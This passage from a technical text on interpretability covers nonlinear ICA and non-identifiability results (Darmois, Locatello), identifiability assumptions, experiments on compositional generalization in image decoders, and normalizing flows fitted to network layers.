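Each term depends on a different source, so each must be constant. For each $k$, either $B_{k1}B_{k2} = 0$ and $s_k$ is a multiple of a single $t$, or $\log p_k$ has a constant second derivative and $p_k$ is Gaussian. If only one source is Gaussian, the other terms are zero, so its term must be zero too.

### A rotation that changes with distance

Two standard Gaussian sources $x$ and $y$ escape this argument. Their joint density depends only on the distance $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ from the origin, so any rotation of the plane gives two new standard Gaussian variables that are just as independent. Nonlinear maps can do more. Let each point rotate about the origin by an angle that depends on its own distance, $\theta = (\pi/2)\,r^2$:

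$$u = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad v = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

Every point stays on its circle, so the Gaussian density is the same at a point and at its image. The map also preserves area. In polar coordinates it keeps the radius fixed and shifts the angle by an amount that depends on the radius, like a NICE coupling layer, so its determinant is 1. The pair $(u, v)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(x, y)$. The map is a diffeomorphism, because $r^2$ is smooth and rotating back by the same angle undoes it.

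| Point $(x, y)$ | $r$ | Angle | Image $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $1$ | 90° | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $1$ | 90° | $(-1, 0)$ |
| $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | $\sqrt2$ | 180° | $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $\sqrt2$ | 180° | $(-1, -1)$ |

At $r = 1$ the new coordinates are $(-y, x)$, and at $r = \sqrt2$ they are $(-x, -y)$. So $u$ equals $-y$ on the first circle and $-x$ on the second. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes $u$ but not $x$, and going from $(1, 0)$ to $(\sqrt2, 0)$ changes $u$ but not $y$.

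A flow that turns activations into independent standard normal coordinates reaches the same likelihood with $(u, v)$ as with $(x, y)$. The difference matters to anyone who wants the sources, because the best linear probe for $x$ on $(u, v)$ has $R^2 = 1/(1+\pi^2)^2$, which is less than 0.01.

Non-Gaussian sources allow the same freedom. For sources that are uniform on a square, Buchholz and colleagues describe rotations inside a disc that fits in the square, with an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. Points outside the disc don't move, so even complete knowledge of the sources near the edges of the square would not determine the sources in the middle. For other distributions, Gresele and colleagues use each source's cumulative distribution function to convert it to a Gaussian, then rotate and convert back.

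### The Darmois construction

The rotation starts from the true sources. The French statistician Georges Darmois found in the early 1950s that one can produce independent coordinates from the mixtures alone, without knowing anything about the sources. For two units with activations $(a, b)$, set

$$z_1 = P(A \le a), \qquad z_2 = P(B \le b \mid A = a),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two units as random variables. Each output is the share of inputs that fall at or below the observed value, with $z_2$ counting only inputs that have the same $a$. Within any such group $z_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Since this holds for every $a$, knowing $a$ gives no information about $z_2$, and the two outputs are independent. This is the recipe that already gave two different answers for the sheared square.

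Take the linear layer $(a, b) = (x + y,\; y)$ with standard Gaussian sources. Here $A$ has variance 2, and given $A = a$, the other unit is Gaussian with mean $a/2$ and variance $1/2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the construction gives

$$z_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad z_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-x}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The construction has found the sum and the difference of the sources. If we list the units in the order $b$, $a$ instead, the outputs are $\Phi(y)$ and $\Phi(x)$, which are the true sources up to relabelling. The distribution of the activations gives no reason to prefer either order. The construction can succeed only if the first unit already depends on a single source, because $z_1$ is always a function of that unit alone.

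The choice is much wider than the order of the units. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that one can first replace $a$ with another function of both units, so almost any function of the activations can serve as an "independent component". One can then reshape each output to match the distribution its source is supposed to have.

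In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), the standard reference for this result, Hyvarinen and Pajunen proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if nothing restricts the mixing function, and showed how to construct families of them. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares their method for more than two variables to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, because it makes each new variable independent of all the earlier ones, just as Gram–Schmidt makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still gives non-uniqueness as the basic negative result. For any activations with a positive density, the Darmois construction returns uniform sources, and every volume-preserving map of the unit cube to itself turns that solution into another.

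Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent outputs even if the sources were dependent. Suppose that cars higher in a street photograph tend to be further away and appear smaller. A coordinate that retains a car's vertical position and one that retains its apparent size are then dependent, so a flow that makes its coordinates independent cannot have recovered these two factors.

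### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello and colleagues put the same difficulty in the language of disentanglement. Their theorem takes two or more factors $z$ with any distribution whose density is a product of one density per factor. It states that there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$, from the range of the factors to itself, such that

1. $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and
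2. every coordinate of $f(z)$ changes with every factor, at almost every point.

The rotation by $(\pi/2)r^2$ is one such map for two Gaussians, and replacing $\pi/2$ by any other nonzero constant gives another.

Suppose a method finds a code that separates the factors $z$ perfectly. The same inputs could have come from factors $\hat z = f(z)$, through a generator that applies $f^{-1}$ and then the original generator. The code is completely entangled relative to $\hat z$. Both models give exactly the same distribution over inputs, so no method that uses only the data can determine whether $z$ or $\hat z$ are the true factors.

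They note that this does not make unsupervised learning hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. But success then depends on the method's built-in preferences matching the data. They ran six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting, and the seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

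For a flow fitted to a layer, independent coordinates are evidence that the flow has modelled the distribution of the activations well. One can use such a flow to draw realistic activations or to flag unusual ones. It is not evidence that the layer is factorized. Consider three independent factors and two units,

$$\alpha = (x + z,\; y + z).$$

Adding 0.1 to $x$ and $y$ and subtracting 0.1 from $z$ leaves the activations unchanged, but adding 0.1 to $x$ alone changes them. The loss of information is therefore not uniform in the sense of the previous section, and no invertible map separates the factors. The Darmois construction still produces two independent coordinates.

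### Two separating maps for the same labelled factors

Labels remove most of this freedom. Suppose an experimenter knows the value of every factor for every input, and that two invertible maps $T$ and $T'$ both separate the factors, with blocks that retain them. Write

$$T(\alpha(x_1,\dots,x_N)) = [\beta_1(x_1),\dots,\beta_N(x_N)], \quad T'(\alpha(x_1,\dots,x_N)) = [\gamma_1(x_1),\dots,\gamma_N(x_N)].$$

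Since $\beta_j$ retains its factor, we can read $x_j$ off the block and then compute $\gamma_j(x_j)$. This defines a map $D_j = \gamma_j \circ \beta_j^{-1}$ from one version of the block to the other. It is invertible, because $\gamma_j$ retains the factor too and we can make the same trip in reverse. On every activation that the layer produces, then,

$$T'(\alpha) = [D_1(\beta_1),\dots,D_N(\beta_N)].$$

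The two maps agree up to an invertible map within each block. The derivation doesn't require the factors to be independent or to have any particular distribution.

If a factor has a single coordinate that fills an interval, a continuous $D_j$ can only stretch its scale unevenly and perhaps reverse it. It can change a block with more coordinates in more ways. If we count an object's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$ as one two-dimensional factor, the rotation by $(\pi/2)r^2$ is a harmless change within a block. It mixes factors only if we count $x$ and $y$ separately.

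The agreement holds only on activations that the data reach. Add a third unit $w$ to the sheared square that is 0 on every input, and compare

$$T(a, b, w) = (a,\; b - c\,a^2,\; w), \qquad T'(a, b, w) = (a,\; b - c\,a^2 + 5aw,\; w).$$

Both maps are diffeomorphisms and recover $x$ and $y$ exactly while $w = 0$, but they give different values for $y$ once something moves $w$ away from 0. In a layer with thousands of units and a handful of factors, most directions are like $w$. Gaps in the data have the same effect. If large objects never appear on the left in the training pictures, two maps can give the same values for every training picture and quite different values for a large object on the left.

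This affects interchange interventions, which replace part of one input's activations with the matching part from another. Suppose we take the block for $x$ from an input with $x = x'$, put it into the activations of an input with $y = y'$, and undo the map. If the maps separate the factors on every combination, the result is the same with $T$ or $T'$, because the ambiguity within blocks cancels out. Both give $\alpha(x', y')$, the activations the layer would have computed for that combination. If the combination lies in a gap, the two results can differ.

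Replacing only part of a block is also unsafe. If an angle is stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, combining the first coordinate for 90° with the second for 0° gives $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no angle.

### Two sets of factors for the same layer

Labels for one set of factors don't rule out another set. In the sheared square with $c = 1$, the layer is $\alpha = (x,\; y + x^2)$, and the map $(a, b) \mapsto (a,\; b - a^2)$ separates $x$ and $y$, as before. If the second factor is instead $w = y + x^2$, the layer is $(x, w)$, which passes even the strict test of single units without any transformation.

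On the square, $x$ and $w$ cannot vary separately, because $w$ has to lie between $x^2 - 1$ and $x^2 + 1$. This distinguishes $(x, w)$ from $(x, y)$, but the difference disappears if $x$ and $y$ range over the whole plane, as Gaussian factors do, because $(x, w)$ then fills the whole plane too. Independence would still favour $(x, y)$ in that case, but only because we assumed that $x$ and $y$ were the independent pair.

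The choice affects interventions. Start from $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, where the activations are $(1, 1.5)$, and set $x$ to 0. Holding $y$ fixed gives $(0, 0.5)$. Holding $w$ fixed gives $(0, 1.5)$, which would require $y = 1.5$, a value outside the square. So two experimenters who both "change only the first factor" make different edits to the same activations, and one of them produces activations that the layer never computes. (The choice of factors comes up again with a network trained on the board game Othello.)

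### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Without labels for the factors, further assumptions about the sources or the mixing function can narrow the solutions down. Each leaves something open:

| Assumption | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An observed variable changes the sources' distributions | Their order and a function of each source, which depends on how the distributions change |
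| The sources are time series with sufficient dependence over time | Their order and a monotonic rescaling of each |
| The activations are a sum of sufficiently nonlinear terms, one per block | The order of the blocks and an invertible map within each |
| The mixing function preserves distances locally | The order, signs and origins of the sources |
| The mixing function preserves angles | The same, and one scale common to all sources |
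| The density jumps where a factor crosses certain thresholds | The order and direction of the factors, and everything between thresholds |

**Auxiliary variables.** *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) assumes that the experimenter observes something besides the mixtures, such as a class label, which changes how the sources are distributed. Suppose $x$ has variance 1 under one label and variance 4 under another, while $y$ has variance 1 under both, and all are Gaussian with mean zero. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

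$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac38\,x^2 - \log 2.$$

An experimenter can compute this ratio from the activations whatever change of coordinates the layer applies, because the change multiplies both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels. The ratio determines $x^2$, and a third label that changes the variance of $y$ gives $y^2$ in the same way. The rotation by $(\pi/2)r^2$ is no longer a possible solution, because the distribution under the second label is not the same in all directions.

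In general, the experimenter does not know how the variances change, and can then infer from the ratios only that the squares of the recovered sources are linear combinations of the squares of the true sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues use linear ICA to undo this remaining mixing. They credit a 2020 paper by Khemakhem and colleagues with the strongest results of this type, which no longer require the sources to be independent when one pools all the labels.

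More varied labels leave less ambiguity. If the label changes both the means and the variances of Gaussian sources, each recovered source and its square must be linear combinations of $x$, $x^2$, $y$, $y^2$ and a constant. If a recovered source included $x^2$, its square would include $x^4$, and if it included both $x$ and $y$, its square would include $xy$. Neither term is allowed, so each recovered source is a true source up to scale and shift. With two sources, this argument needs at least five labels.

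Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020) applied the theory in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks*, using a flow based on Real NVP. They extracted 22 variables that they judged meaningful from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

**Additive decoders.** Some layers, and some image generators, add up one contribution per factor: $\alpha = f(x) + g(y)$. A picture of two objects that never overlap on a black background has this form. Suppose other coordinates $(u, v)$ give a sum of the same kind, $p(u) + q(v)$. Differentiating the sum by $u$ and then by $v$ gives zero. Written in terms of the original factors, with subscripts for derivatives, this is

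$$f''(x)\,x_u x_v + f'(x)\,x_{uv} + g''(y)\,y_u y_v + g'(y)\,y_{uv} = 0.$$

Here $f'$, $f''$, $g'$ and $g''$ are vectors with one entry per unit. If they are linearly independent, every coefficient must vanish, so $x_u x_v = 0$ and $x$ depends on only one of the new coordinates. The same holds for $y$. This argument does not assume that the factors are independent, but it does depend on the nonlinearity. The sheared square fails the linear independence condition because its second term is linear, which makes $g''$ zero. It is additive for both pairs of factors discussed above, as $(x, x^2) + (0, y)$ and as $(x, 0) + (0, w)$. Adding a third unit that computes $y^2$ rules out the second pair. In terms of $x$ and $w$, that unit is $(w - x^2)^2$, which contains the product $-2wx^2$ and so is not a function of $x$ plus a function of $w$.

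**Restricted mixing functions.** A local isometry preserves small distances. If two local isometries produce the same activations from different sources, the map from one set of sources to the other also preserves distances, so it is a fixed rotation or reflection combined with a shift. The theorem for linear ICA then applies, provided at most one source is Gaussian. Buchholz and colleagues extend this result to conformal maps, which preserve angles but may change scale from place to place. They need only mild conditions on the densities for three or more sources. They prove it for two sources when each has a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive constants on that range.

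The rotation by $(\pi/2)r^2$ is far from conformal. At $(1, 0)$ it reduces the right angle between the two axis directions to about 18°. But a fixed rotation preserves angles, so two Gaussian sources remain ambiguous.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that restricting the mixing to volume-preserving functions leaves a large family of wrong solutions, even if the distribution of the sources is known. Building a flow only from NICE's shifts, which preserve volume, therefore does not make the sources identifiable. Gresele and colleagues propose requiring each source to move the mixtures in a direction perpendicular to the others, which excludes the Darmois solutions. So far Buchholz and colleagues have proved only a local form of identifiability for such functions. The sheared square preserves volume but violates all the other geometric conditions. These conditions are assumptions about the layer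 itself, which may not satisfy them.

A weaker goal is to recover quantized factors, meaning only the range each factor falls in. Suppose the density of the inputs jumps wherever $x$ crosses one of several thresholds, whatever the value of $y$, and likewise for $y$. A diffeomorphism multiplies the density by a smooth positive factor, so it can bend the lines where the density jumps but cannot remove the jumps. Suppose also that in the new coordinates all the jumps again lie along complete lines parallel to the axes. Lines cross exactly when they belong to different factors, and an invertible continuous map preserves which lines cross. The new grid must therefore match the old one, up to swapping the axes or reversing their direction, so each input's cell is known. The factors' exact values within a cell remain undetermined, because a rotation within a small disc inside the cell would leave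 all the jumps in place.

### When recovered blocks keep their causal meaning

Several of these results recover whole blocks but not the coordinates within them. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether this matters when intervening on the blocks. They treat the recovered coordinates as the variables of a detailed causal model and human concepts as the variables of a simpler one. A constructive causal abstraction links the two models by computing each concept from one block. It also requires that setting a block to a fixed value have the same effect on the concepts as setting the block's concept to the corresponding value in the simpler model.

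Their theorem assumes that both models are deterministic, that the blocks and an exact abstraction are given, and that every intervention sets whole blocks. Under these assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of invertible maps within blocks followed by a reordering of coordinates. The record of which block belongs to which concept must be updated to match the reordering. Block identifiability leaves exactly this kind of ambiguity, so the abstractions are preserved.

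A change of coordinates that mixes blocks can ruin the abstraction. For example, two binary variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be replaced by $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they are equal. Setting $x_1$ to 0 then means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value given to $y_1$ depends on the current state instead of being fixed. The concept $x_1$ also depends on both new coordinates, so no single block contains it.

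An abstraction can remain valid after such mixing if it ignores the details that the mixing changes. Suppose four binary variables are split into two blocks of two, and each concept records only whether the two variables in its block differ. Adding $x_3$ (by exclusive or) to both $x_1$ and $x_2$ mixes the blocks but leaves the concept $x_1 \oplus x_2$ unchanged, since the two additions cancel. The theorem guarantees only that the abstraction that retains the complete value of every block fails. A successful intervention on a coarse concept is therefore weak evidence that the blocks are right.

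They also tried block edits on small additive autoencoders. Each ten-dimensional observation was the sum of two terms, each generated by its own two factors, and the autoencoders had one block for each term. They used labels to find a direction for one concept in each block of a reference model, edited the block to change that concept, and transferred the edit to separately trained models. The edited outputs differed from the correct observations by at most 1.2% of the observations' variance. An affine map (a matrix and a shift) was enough to match corresponding blocks between models, although the theorem allows any invertible map.

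The researchers acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. Their architecture matched the process that generated the data, and they kept only models that reconstructed their inputs accurately. Six of the ten additional autoencoders failed that check, with reconstruction errors near 10%, so even under these conditions training often failed to find the solution to which the identifiability theory applies.

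## An image decoder that receives position already separated

Zaghw and colleagues had to recover blocks before they could edit them, but Liang and colleagues gave a network its factors in separate units from the start. They wanted to know whether the network could then draw combinations of factors that were missing from its training data. This ability, called compositional generalization, is one of the main reasons for wanting factorized layers.

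### One bump and a missing region

The network is a decoder, meaning that it turns a short code into a picture. It receives a position $(x, y)$ and has to draw a greyscale image, typically 28 by 28 pixels, with one blurred spot there. The correct brightness of pixel $(i, j)$ is a Gaussian bump,

$$B_{ij}(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-x)^2 + (j-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the spot. The training pictures include no bumps centred in a large square in the middle of the image, so the training positions form a square ring. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ still occurs in training, and only certain combinations are missing. In other runs the missing region was a corner.

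Liang and colleagues tried several input codes, including a positional code. The ramp code has two units, one for $x$ and one for $y$. The one-hot code has 28 units for each coordinate, with one unit on in each group. The bump code uses the same 56 units but activates several neighbouring units in each group, most strongly near the coordinate's value. In every code, each unit depends on $x$ or $y$ but never on both, so the input passes even the strict test of single units. The main decoder has four convolutional layers with ReLUs, which enlarge a 7-by-7 grid to the full image.

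With all of these codes, the decoders failed over most of the missing region. Near its border, where a bump overlaps bumps from the training set, some bumps were partly right. Further in, the decoders drew several bumps at once, some at the requested $x$ but with a $y$ from the ring, and others at the requested $y$ but with an $x$ from the ring.

To check where these pictures came from, the researchers replaced the code for $y$ with its average over the training set, then did the same for $x$, and added the two resulting pictures. The sum closely resembled what the decoder drew for the missing combination. The decoder had apparently combined training pictures that matched the requested $x$ *or* $y$, although the task required the one position that matched both.

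Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, offer a theory that fits this failure well. They study kernel models, which apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to the input and train only a linear readout. They also assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does for the one-hot code. For a pair $(x, y)$ from the training set, such a model computes

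$$f_1(x) + f_2(y) + f_{12}(x, y),$$

and the last term lets it memorize any value at all. For a pair it has never seen, the last term is absent and the output is just $f_1(x) + f_2(y)$.

A pixel in the middle of the missing square is dark in practically every training picture, so training doesn't push $f_1$ or $f_2$ above zero there, and the pixel stays dark even when the bump belongs on it. A pixel on the ring is bright in some training pictures. Part of that brightness goes into $f_1(x)$, so the pixel lights up whenever $x$ has the same value. The correct brightness is the product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, but the model can only add two such functions.

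The theorem doesn't strictly cover these decoders, which train all their layers. The bump and ramp codes also represent neighbouring positions similarly, which probably explains the partial success near the border.

### What falls with depth

Liang and colleagues trace the failure to the decoder's later layers, which in their view mix the factors again. They support this with two measurements at each layer. One is the $R^2$ of linear probes for $x$ and $y$. The other uses the Jacobian $J$ of the activations $\alpha$, whose two columns show how the activations move when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly. From $g = J^\top J$ they compute

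$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx} + g_{yy}}.$$

Here $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are the squared lengths of the two columns, and $g_{xy}$ is their inner product. The score is 1 where changes in $x$ and $y$ move the activations in perpendicular directions. It can't fall below 0.5, because $|g_{xy}|$ is at most half of $g_{xx} + g_{yy}$. Averaging over a grid of positions gives one number per layer.

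Both measurements decline fairly gradually with depth. The score drops more sharply in shallow networks with the ramp code. The researchers suggest this is probably because these networks have only a few layers to expand two numbers into a picture.

The sheared square shows how little a low score has to mean. For $\alpha = (x,\; y + x^2)$ the columns of $J$ are $(1, 2x)$ and $(0, 1)$, so $g_{xx} = 1 + 4x^2$, $g_{yy} = 1$ and $g_{xy} = 2x$. The score is

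$$1 - \frac{2|x|}{2 + 4x^2} = 1 - \frac{|x|}{1 + 2x^2}.$$

It equals 1 at $x = 0$, falls to a minimum of about 0.65 at $x = \pm 1/\sqrt2$, and averages about 0.73 over the square. Yet subtracting the square of the first unit from the second unit separates the factors exactly.

Linear layers can score low as well, and a layer that merges different inputs can score close to 1:

| Layer | Score | Linear block test | Separating invertible map |
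|---|---|---|---|
| $(x + y,\; x - y)$ | 1 | passes | exists |
| $(x + y,\; y)$ | 0.67 | passes | exists |
| $(x,\; y + x^2)$ | 0.65 to 1 | fails | exists |
| $x + 0.01\,y$ (one unit) | 0.99 | fails | none |

The single unit in the last row has the same activation at $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. It scores well only because its activation hardly changes with $y$, which makes $g_{xy}$ small compared with $g_{xx}$.

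The score also poorly distinguishes a correct picture from a superposed one. If a correct bump lies away from the image's edges, moving it sideways and moving it up change the pixels in perpendicular directions, so the score is practically 1. An idealized superposed picture has bumps above and below the missing square at the requested $x$, and bumps to its left and right at the requested $y$. Changing $x$ and changing $y$ affect separate sets of pixels, so the score is again 1.

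The superposed picture passes the linear block test without any transformation, because its pixels above and below the square depend only on $x$ and those to the left and right depend only on $y$. Correct bumps centred on each of the 784 pixels fail the test, because at most $28 + 28 - 1 = 55$ of the 784 new coordinates can depend on a single factor, by the same count as for the one-hot code for pairs. A decoder that generalized perfectly would therefore fail the linear block test at its output.

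Liang and colleagues also map $\sqrt{\det g}$, the area that a small patch of positions takes up in activation space. In the convolutional decoders, this area is badly distorted in the missing region. They call the distortion manifold warping and blame it for the failure, but two of their other results make it doubtful as a general explanation. Fully connected decoders fail in a similar way, although their distortion in the missing region seems to go in the opposite direction. A separate experiment had only one factor, rotation, so there were no factors to entangle. A network received $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and had to draw a handwritten 4 rotated by $\theta$, with no training pictures between 160° and 200°. In that gap it drew blends of the pictures at 160° and 200°, even though its hidden layers showed no significant deformation.

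### The hidden layers are still factorized

Liang and colleagues never fit an invertible map $T$ to their decoders, but for the training region we can work out whether a separating $T$ exists without fitting one.

If the decoder draws every training bump correctly, each hidden layer must be injective on the training positions. If two positions produced the same activations in a layer, the later layers would turn them into the same picture, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The derivative condition also holds, because a correct bump moves in whatever direction its position does. If a small shift of the position in some direction did not change a layer's activations, it would not change the picture either.

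So each hidden layer embeds the training region, apart from the kinks that ReLUs introduce. When the middle of the region is missing, the region is a ring and the disc theorem doesn't apply, but the counting argument for $2k + 2$ dimensions still does. With two factors, that argument requires six units, and the fully connected decoders have 256 in each hidden layer while the convolutional ones have thousands. A separating $T$ therefore exists for every hidden layer, with kinks where the layer has them.

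A trained decoder is never exactly right, but if every picture it produces is within a distance $e$ of the correct one, two positions must have different activations whenever their correct pictures are more than $2e$ apart. Positions a tiny fraction of a pixel apart could still have the same activations.

In the missing region the outputs are wrong, so we can't infer injectivity from them in this way. The superposed pictures still show the requested $x$ and $y$ whenever both kinds of bump appear, which suggests that the last layer still encodes both values. If a picture contains only one kind of bump, the output may no longer encode one of the coordinates, though earlier layers could still encode it.

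By the general definition, then, these decoders keep the factors they were trained on separate. The directions for $x$ and $y$ do become less straight and less close to perpendicular with depth. This may well matter to the next layer, but it doesn't mean the factor structure has been destroyed.

### Two remedies

The first remedy changes the architecture so that each of the 28 values of $x$ and the 28 values of $y$ has its own 28-by-28 matrix of trainable weights. Convolutional layers turn the two selected matrices into a picture. Without a penalty on the matrices, this network had the lowest error of all versions on familiar combinations but the highest on missing ones.

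Liang and colleagues therefore write each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers times a row of numbers. One penalty favours sums in which a few patterns dominate, which makes the matrix approximately low-rank. Another penalizes variation within the columns and rows of numbers. The first penalty alone helped only slightly. The second helped considerably but raised the error on familiar combinations, and the two together gave the best results on missing ones. The matrices then showed vertical or horizontal bands at the chosen coordinate. The second penalty encourages these bands, because it directly favours patterns that stay constant along a row or column.

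The other remedy changes the training data instead of the network. The researchers added pictures of stripes, each a blurred line at one value of $x$ or $y$, with $-1$ as the input for the other coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when given a full pair $(x, y)$. When the training set also included some bumps from outside the missing region, the network drew proper bumps inside the region too.

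Stripes make the task easier because the network can check for "right $x$ and right $y$" with the same rule at every pixel. Suppose each stripe has brightness 1 along its centre. The summed brightness $s$ is then 2 where two stripes cross and about 1 elsewhere along their length. A ReLU that computes $\max(s - 1.5,\; 0)$ leaves a spot at the crossing and removes the rest. The units that Liang and colleagues examined fit this account, with stripe-like responses in early layers and more localized ones in later layers.

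Adding stripes to the training set greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed to put the darkest pixel at the right $x$ and $y$ 90% of the time (the bumps are dark on a light background). With bumps alone, this number grew roughly as $N^3$ for an image of side $N$, faster than the number of pixels. With stripes added, it grew linearly, and $2N$ stripes and about $7N$ bumps were enough, or 252 examples for $N = 28$. The $2N$ stripes alone also met the criterion, but only because it checks location, and the network still drew crosses instead of bumps.

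The stripes also run through the missing square, so pixels there are no longer dark throughout training. In the kernel account, this alone makes $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(y)$ positive at those pixels, and their sum is the cross that the network produced. Liang and colleagues conclude that the factors have to be rendered separately in image space, but their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of doing so from the benefit of lighting up those pixels.

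### Factorization and new combinations

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether factorized layers help with new combinations, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear. The bump decoder shows that separating the factors isn't enough, because its input is as well separated as a code can be and it still fails to draw the missing bumps. The existence of $T$ doesn't help predict the outcome either, because a decoder that draws the training bumps correctly has such a map in its hidden layers whether or not it can draw the missing ones.

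Restricting how the decoder combines the factors can help. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, show this for additive decoders. When a picture is a sum $f(x) + g(y)$, we have

$$\alpha(x, y) = \alpha(x, y_0) + \alpha(x_0, y) - \alpha(x_0, y_0),$$

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. They trained decoders on images of two balls moving up and down, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing images and an otherwise unrestricted one could not. On those images the recovered heights had an average rank correlation with the true ones of about 0.90 for the additive decoder and 0.74 for the other. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement alone would not have been sufficient, since two decoders that agree on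 all the training data can differ anywhere else.

They also point out that the result carries over to products, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The Gaussian bump is such a case, and its brightness satisfies

$$B(x, y) = \frac{B(x, y_0)\,B(x_0, y)}{B(x_0, y_0)}$$

at every pixel. Take $\sigma = 1$ and look at the pixel in the centre of a missing bump, with $x_0$ and $y_0$ each three pixels away. The three familiar pictures have brightness 0.0111, 0.0111 and 0.000123 at this pixel, and the formula gives 1, as it should. The training pictures thus determine the missing bump in principle, but only through brightness values so small that a squared-error loss hardly registers them. (The decoder also needs to be told $x$ and $y$. From the pictures alone it couldn't identify them, because the logarithm of a round bump is a sum for any pair of perpendicular axes.)

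Such a restriction isn't always necessary. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) compares generative models with encoders that have no decoder. After an additional training stage called replay, the generative models reached 83.4% accuracy on unseen combinations with a constrained decoder and 78.5% with a more flexible one. The encoders stayed below 0.01%, although all the models scored above 99% on familiar combinations. The flexible decoder presumably succeeded because training happened to favour the right solution, but Liang's decoders show that it doesn't always do so.

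A model can give wrong answers for new inputs even when the task only requires addition. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider a model that has to add two numbers between $-4$ and $4$, after training on all pairs in which at least one number is 0. If each number accounts for 40% of the model's internal code and the specific pair for the other 20%, then by their formula the model's answers for new pairs are two thirds of the correct sum. The answers are too small because part of what the model learned went into the memorized term $f_{12}$, which is useless for a new pair. They found similar shrinkage in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that learned to add the values of pictured digits or objects.

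The case for linear structure is stronger for networks that only have to recognize the factors. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider a fixed encoder with one linear classifier per concept. They require the classifiers to be right on every combination of concept values, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations they were trained on. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the activations must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes in different concepts must point in perpendicular directions. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent drives such classifiers towards the boundary with the widest margin. Because the probabilities must be the same for every permitted training subset, changing one concept must then shift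 the activations by the same amount whatever the other concepts are.

Real image encoders such as CLIP and DINO represent concepts only partly as a sum of one vector per concept. Such a sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance that mattered to the classifiers, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models in which it explained more also did better on unseen combinations of concepts. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, but it held for several data sets and training sets of very different sizes.

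The one-hot input of the bump decoder meets both of the conditions set by Uselis and colleagues, since the codes for $x$ and $y$ occupy separate units. A linear classifier could read off $x$ for every missing combination. But the decoder must turn the two values into one spot, and their theorem gives no guarantee for that task. Uselis and colleagues consider only linear classifiers because a flexible enough readout could make any injective encoder appear compositional by memorizing the answer for each combination.

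## Normalizing flows fitted to image networks

The argument that the bump decoders have separating maps in their hidden layers doesn't show how to find one. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer looked for such maps by attaching a normalizing flow to one layer of a trained image network. They left the network unchanged and trained the flow to produce separate blocks for concepts such as digit and colour. Other groups fitted flows to image generators to change one attribute of a face without changing the rest. These results date from 2020 and 2021, and newer models have since replaced the networks involved.

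### Training on pairs that share a concept

The flow $T$ turns a layer's activations $\alpha$ into $K + 1$ blocks,

$$T(\alpha) = [\beta_0, \beta_1, \dots, \beta_K].$$

Blocks 1 to $K$ each represent one concept. Block 0, the residual, holds everything else, because a few concepts never describe a picture completely and $T$ must not lose information. To edit a picture, one makes an interchange intervention on a block and runs the rest of the network on the new activations. The flow is a stack of coupling layers, with steps in between that rescale and shuffle the coordinates.

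Esser and colleagues don't need the value of a concept for each picture. They need pairs of pictures that share it, such as two 7s in different colours. Let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the activations for a pair that shares concept $F$, with blocks $\beta_k$ and $\beta'_k$. The model assumes that all blocks of the first picture are standard normal and independent, and that the second picture resembles the first only in block $F$:

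$$\beta'_F \sim \mathcal N\big(\sigma\beta_F,\; (1-\sigma^2)I\big), \qquad \beta'_k \sim \mathcal N(0, I) \;\text{ for } k \neq F.$$

The correlation $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. Applying the density formula for flows to both pictures and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for the pair, up to a constant:

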